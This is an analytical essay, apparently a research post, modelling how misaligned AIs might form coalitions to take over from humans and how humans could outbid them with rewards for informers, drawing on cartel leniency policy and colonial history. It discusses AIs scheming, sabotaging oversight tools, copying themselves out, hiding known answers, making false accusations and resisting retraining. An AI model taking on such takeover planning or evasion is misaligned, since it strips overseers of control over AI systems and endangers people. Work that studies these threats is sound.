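A small coalition also gives the AIs it leaves out a reason to inform on it. Suppose five AIs hold 5 units each, humans hold the other 75, and any three of the AIs have a 60% chance of taking everything. Three AIs that shared equally would each expect 20 units. They would want a fourth member only if it raised their chance of success to at least 80%, since each would then get 25 units after a victory instead of 33.3. The two AIs left out would probably lose what they had, so they would have good reason to warn humans even without a reward, as long as humans let them keep their 5 units.

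The coalition could try to keep its plan secret from the AIs it left out, or pay them to stay quiet. AIs that were unsure of their strength might also want more members than they needed, as political parties seem to in turbulent times.

### What each side could pay

The three parties in the original example are not equally strong. Together, A and B have a 60% chance of defeating humans, but neither can do it alone. Suppose that humans can take B's 5 units without a fight if A informs on B, and that humans end up with everything if they defeat an attack.

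B will lose everything if A informs, so it would offer A almost any share not to. Even if B offered all 100 units, A would have only a 60% chance of getting them, so the offer would have an expected value of 60. Humans expect to keep 0.4 × 100 = 40 units if the AIs attack together. If A informs on B, humans and A have all 100 units to share, so humans would give A up to 100 − 40 = 60, which equals the expected value of B's best offer.

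A fight would probably destroy something, though. If it destroyed 20 units, the winner would have only 80. B's best offer would be worth 0.6 × 80 = 48 to A. Humans would expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 from the fight and would offer up to 68 to avoid it. In general, humans can outbid B by exactly the amount that a fight would destroy, whatever the AIs' chance of success.

A also has to consider whether it would ever receive the payment. Suppose humans would keep their promise with probability *q* and B with probability *r*, and a broken promise would leave A with nothing. If a fight would destroy 20 units, A prefers the humans' best offer when

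68 × q > 48 × r, or q / r > 0.71

| Units a fight would destroy | Most A can expect from B | Most humans would pay A | Humans win the bidding if *q* / *r* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 20 | 48 | 68 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 30 | 80 | 0.38 |

Humans can therefore outbid B even if A trusts them somewhat less than it trusts B. They might also offer more than these figures, since they would be saving their lives as well as their resources. But 68 units is most of what humans own, and B's best offer leaves B with nothing, so both sides would prefer to bid less.

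### Offering the same reward to both AIs

Humans could give up much less by promising a reward to whichever AI informs on the other first. If a fight would destroy 20 units, A and B together expect 48 from an attack, so however they plan to divide the gains, at least one of them expects no more than 24. Humans could tempt that AI with slightly more than 24 units and keep almost 76, compared with the 32 they could expect from a fight.

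A larger coalition is easier to break. If three AIs shared the same 48 units, at least one would expect 16 or less. An AI with diminishing returns would also accept a smaller offer, about 14 units if it valued resources at the square root of their amount.

A smaller reward could work if the AIs distrusted each other. Suppose A and B plan an even split, and an AI loses everything if its partner informs first. If both decide to inform, each is equally likely to be first. The table shows how likely A must think B is to inform for A to prefer informing as well.

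| What the first informer keeps, including its own 5 units | Chance of B informing at which A should inform too |
|---|---|
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 15 | 55% |
| 20 | 29% |
| More than 24 | Any |

Competition authorities use this kind of distrust against cartels. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has automatically spared a firm from prosecution if it is the first to report its cartel and no investigation has begun. Firms applied for leniency about once a year under an older policy, but soon applied more than once a month under the new one. The auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's had secretly agreed on the commissions they charged sellers. Christie's gave evidence to the department in 2000 and avoided prosecution. Sotheby's pleaded guilty, and its former chairman went to prison.

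It is harder to tell how many cartels leniency prevents, because nobody can count the ones that stay secret. Some firms report only after a cartel has begun to fail, as Shell did with the wax cartel. Many of the international cartels convicted since 1990 lasted for years, even though American authorities offered leniency for most of that time.

Leniency usually spares a firm from punishment but doesn't pay it anything. That may be enough for a firm whose illegal profits are small compared with the fines and prison sentences it risks. A and B have much more to gain. An amnesty that just let A keep its own 5 units would persuade A to inform only if A was almost certain that B was about to inform too. Humans would probably have to offer a substantial reward as well.

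Firms can also see that the authorities have kept their promises to earlier informers, but AIs would have no such record to rely on. Developers now usually retrain or shut down an AI they discover is misaligned, so an AI that confessed could expect to lose everything it wanted.

### Would AIs trust humans more than each other?

In 2025 several people debated whether misaligned AIs would rather make deals with humans or with each other. The debate began after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued that humans could defend themselves better than *AI 2027* suggests. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other readers joined in.

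Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably have the motive and the ability to overthrow humans and divide the spoils. A commenter, GideonF, replied that one AI might instead help humans defeat two others in return for 80% of the reachable universe, since an even split with those AIs would give it only a third. If the AI were equally confident of receiving either share, any offer above a third would be enough.

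Tom Davidson also asked why the AIs would side with each other. A single AI that allied with humans could inform on the rest. Humans could make their offers openly and use legal institutions they were already committed to upholding. AIs planning to seize power would have to break the law and lie, which would make their promises to each other less believable. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after undermining the rule of law. He added that humans might need to offer only a little if the AIs had diminishing returns to resources.

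In the bidding example, Davidson's argument means that *q* could be higher than *r*. This seems plausible for a small payment that a company could make immediately, but less so for a share of the universe, because no government can be sure that later governments will honour its promises. Finnveden pointed out that a few individuals could hardly give an AI weapons to defend its share, or legal rights that other humans would be unlikely to take away. He expected the AIs to arrange a takeover so that each kept some bargaining power afterwards, instead of relying on promises. Davidson agreed that AIs might be more willing than humans to set up such arrangements. They might also use a joint successor or another enforcement method that humans didn't know about.

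Humans don't need to be as trustworthy as the AIs if they offer a reward to both. Suppose A and B trust each other completely but think humans are only 50% likely to keep their promise. Humans would then have to promise slightly more than 48 units to beat the 24 that each AI expects from an even split, which is still less than the 68 they would be willing to pay. But a promise of 48 units would be harder to believe than a promise of 24, so a larger offer might make humans seem less reliable.

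### Would humans make the offer?

Finnveden mainly doubted whether humans would act sensibly. Even if they could prevent a takeover by credibly offering AIs a large part of all future resources, he thought they would do so less than half the time. He argued that if humans were depending on such an offer, they should say so clearly, because they would lose a great deal even if it worked. AIs could also make mistakes when negotiating with each other, but he expected companies to keep making them smarter until they stopped making such mistakes.

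Davidson agreed that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at finding useful deals, while humans might not, but he replied that a credible offer wouldn't need everyone's approval, since a few people could deliver what was promised. This would work best for an AI that wanted little. A company could probably give an AI some money or computing power, but it couldn't promise a quarter of all the stars.

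An informer would also be useful only if humans could tell whether it was telling the truth. Finnveden thought humans would eventually be unable to judge which AIs were misaligned, or which technical proposals would leave humans in control. Davidson asked whether debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge, might help. Finnveden doubted it, because an AI can know things that humans can't check and can construct arguments so complicated that nobody can find the flaw.

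Rewards could make this problem worse by giving AIs a reason to accuse innocent rivals. Suppose one AI in ten is plotting against humans, and informers expose every plot but also make convincing false accusations against one in five of the innocent AIs. For every 100 AIs, humans would hear 10 true accusations and 18 false ones. If humans shut down every accused AI, 18 of the 28 would be innocent, and some of those might have been protecting humans.

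Some evidence would be easy to understand. Davidson suggested that an informer might show that another AI had tried to copy itself out of a company's computers, or had known the right answer to a question and concealed it. AIs could avoid such evidence by choosing plans too complicated for an informer to explain. But that would rule out many simpler plans, so the threat of informers could make an attack harder even if nobody informed.

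### Could humans trust the informer?

Thane Ruthenis, who wrote *A Common-Sense Case*, argued in the 2025 debate that humans can't make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they can't check or enforce it. He argued that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. Humans could ask the AI for tools to hold it to the agreement, but he expected it to sabotage the tools in ways humans wouldn't notice, even if the tools came with mathematical proofs.

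The bidding example can include this risk. If humans pay A the 24 units but there is a chance *s* that it later takes everything, they expect

(1 − s) × 76

units from the deal. This is more than the 32 they expect from a fight as long as *s* is below about 58%. Humans could therefore gain by dealing with an AI that they distrusted a great deal. If they were as sure of betrayal as Ruthenis is, they would do better to fight.

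Ruthenis's objection is strongest when A could defeat humans alone, which it can't do in the original example. There, humans could check A's evidence, shut B down and keep A under the same restrictions. They would need to trust A much more if they had to rely on it to defeat B in a war, or if the reward made A strong enough to attack without a partner. They could reduce this danger by delaying most of the reward until they had better safeguards, but then A would have to trust them for longer.

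Humans might also have to make one such deal after another. In a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's *Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, Kokotajlo accepts that humans might form an alliance with all the AIs except one, but asks who the next victim would be after that alliance had won. He expects AIs to gain power relative to humans, so humans would eventually be more of a burden to their allies than a help. An AI might also win human support more easily with persuasive lies than with a real offer.

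### Bargaining speed

When any two of three parties can take everything, any split can be undone by a better offer. Which pair wins may depend on who makes the last offer before someone acts. AIs might be able to exchange thousands of messages while a government discusses its first reply, which would give them an advantage even if all three parties were equally strong.

*A Common-Sense Case* illustrates this with a story about a tribe and two industrial nations that want its land. The nations hate each other, and a member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other. The offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it. But before it has to answer, it meets with its rival several times. Its diplomats hint at the offer to gain an advantage in other negotiations, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap less likely to work. The rival then makes a better offer, and the two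 nations unite against the tribe.

Speed helps AIs outbid humans only if they can make a better offer. If a fight would destroy 20 units, B can't offer A more than an expected 48 units, however many messages it sends. If humans had publicly promised A 60 units, and A trusted them as much as it trusted B, they wouldn't need to answer each of B's offers. Speed gives AIs a greater advantage when the terms are complicated or when humans are slow to discover that they need to bid.

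Davidson argued that AIs could communicate with each other no better than with humans, because they could talk to humans too. That may be true of simple offers, but it is less convincing for complicated agreements. Two AIs might be able to examine a million-word contract in minutes, while humans might need another AI to explain it to them.

### What colonial history suggests

Kokotajlo makes the same comparison as Ruthenis. In the discussion of Hanson's essay, he writes that European powers fought each other constantly yet divided Africa and other regions more or less peacefully, often leaving their local allies out of the deals. Readers of *A Common-Sense Case* dispute this picture. One replies that the colonial powers raced and fought each other with very little cooperation, while native peoples took one side or another. This reader thinks the choice of ally mattered, noting that the Cherokee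 fared much better than the Pequot.

The partition of Africa mostly supports Kokotajlo. Fourteen governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to agree on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. They settled most of the borders later, in treaties between two or three powers at a time. In 1890 Germany recognised British control of Zanzibar, and Britain gave it Heligoland, an island in the North Sea, effectively as a side payment. British and French troops confronted each other at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898, but France withdrew, and the two governments agreed on a boundary the next year. Britain, France and Germany did not go to war with each other over African land in the three decades after the Berlin conference.

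The European powers fought each other in Africa during the First World War, after they had divided the continent. Germany lost its colonies, but other powers took them over, and the people who lived there did not become independent.

Some African rulers did gain from rivalry among Europeans. Menelik II of Ethiopia bought weapons from both France and Italy, defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and kept his country independent. Buganda helped Britain fight the neighbouring kingdom of Bunyoro. Buganda received some of Bunyoro's land and kept more self-government than most of the region, but it still came under British rule. Ethiopia had an army that could win a battle without allies, which gave it a much better fallback than Buganda had.

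North America fits the other side's account better. Britain and France fought several wars there and both needed native allies, so native nations could play the two against each other until Britain drove France out of most of the continent in 1763. The Cherokee may have fared better than the Pequot, but the United States expelled most Cherokee from their land in the 1830s. An alliance with one AI might likewise protect humans only while that AI still had a rival.

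Colonial history differs from the AI case in an important way, because Europeans arrived from outside, whereas humans build AIs and can decide what the AIs are allowed to do. A reply to Kokotajlo makes this point about horses, which lost control to humans but never built humans or put them to work. Kokotajlo answers with an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose people hire Europeans as servants and craftsmen but forbid themselves from learning how European technology works. By 1800 Europeans outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run almost the whole economy. He finds it implausible that the islanders would still be in control. The story shows that a group that starts as servants can gain power, but Kokotajlo chose the rules that made the islanders fall behind.

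Humans could also be divided among themselves, as Africans were. A might ally with one government and B with another, and each government might think it was using its AI against a human rival. Humans would then be bidding against each other as well as against the coalition.

### Proposals for deals with misaligned AIs

Some researchers want developers to prepare such deals in advance. In one of their examples, an AI thinks it has a 20% chance of taking over the world and a 10% chance of destroying it in the attempt. It offers to cooperate in return for 25% of all resources, which is the share Nash's rule would give it. Without a deal, the AI expects 20% and humans expect 70%. A deal saves the other 10%, which the rule splits equally. If humans could show that the AI's real chance of winning was 5%, and the risk of destruction stayed the same, the AI's share would fall to 10%.

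Better security therefore reduces how much humans have to offer. In the bidding example, cutting A and B's chance of success from 60% to 30% would lower the offer needed to tempt one of them from just over 24 units to just over 12. These savings give companies a financial reason to invest in security.

To bargain with humans, an AI would have to reveal that it was misaligned, and humans might then retrain it. Humans would take a similar risk if they revealed their defences. The researchers suggest that each side could send an AI delegate to a secure computer. The delegates would share their sides' secrets, and the computer would publish only their agreement and erase their memories. But an AI would have to believe that humans hadn't tampered with the computer. Even the agreed terms could reveal something about the AI's strength, since an AI that received a 25% share would probably have had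 a fairly good chance of winning.

Developers also test AIs by putting them in fictional situations, so an AI might assume that any offer was another test. A company could promise never to use a fake deal as a trap and keep that promise for years, so that future AIs might find evidence of this in their training data. Companies could also have an independent trust hold the payments, which would help if an AI's wishes were unclear or humans didn't yet know how to satisfy them.

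Courts could make such promises more reliable. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a paper co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, warns that misaligned AIs and humans could end up in a violent conflict, like nations with incompatible goals, and proposes giving AIs legal rights to reduce this risk. If AIs could own property and enforce contracts, A would have more reason to believe an offer from humans, and it would put its property at risk by joining B in an attack. But the same rights could help a misaligned AI acquire resources for a later attack.

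Giving resources to AIs that could do harm also encourages threats. An AI might exaggerate its chance of taking over, or develop dangerous abilities to get better terms. Even an honest deal with one AI would not stop a company from building another that wanted the same thing. If humans started with 100 units and gave each of three AIs in turn a quarter of what was left, they would end up with about 42.
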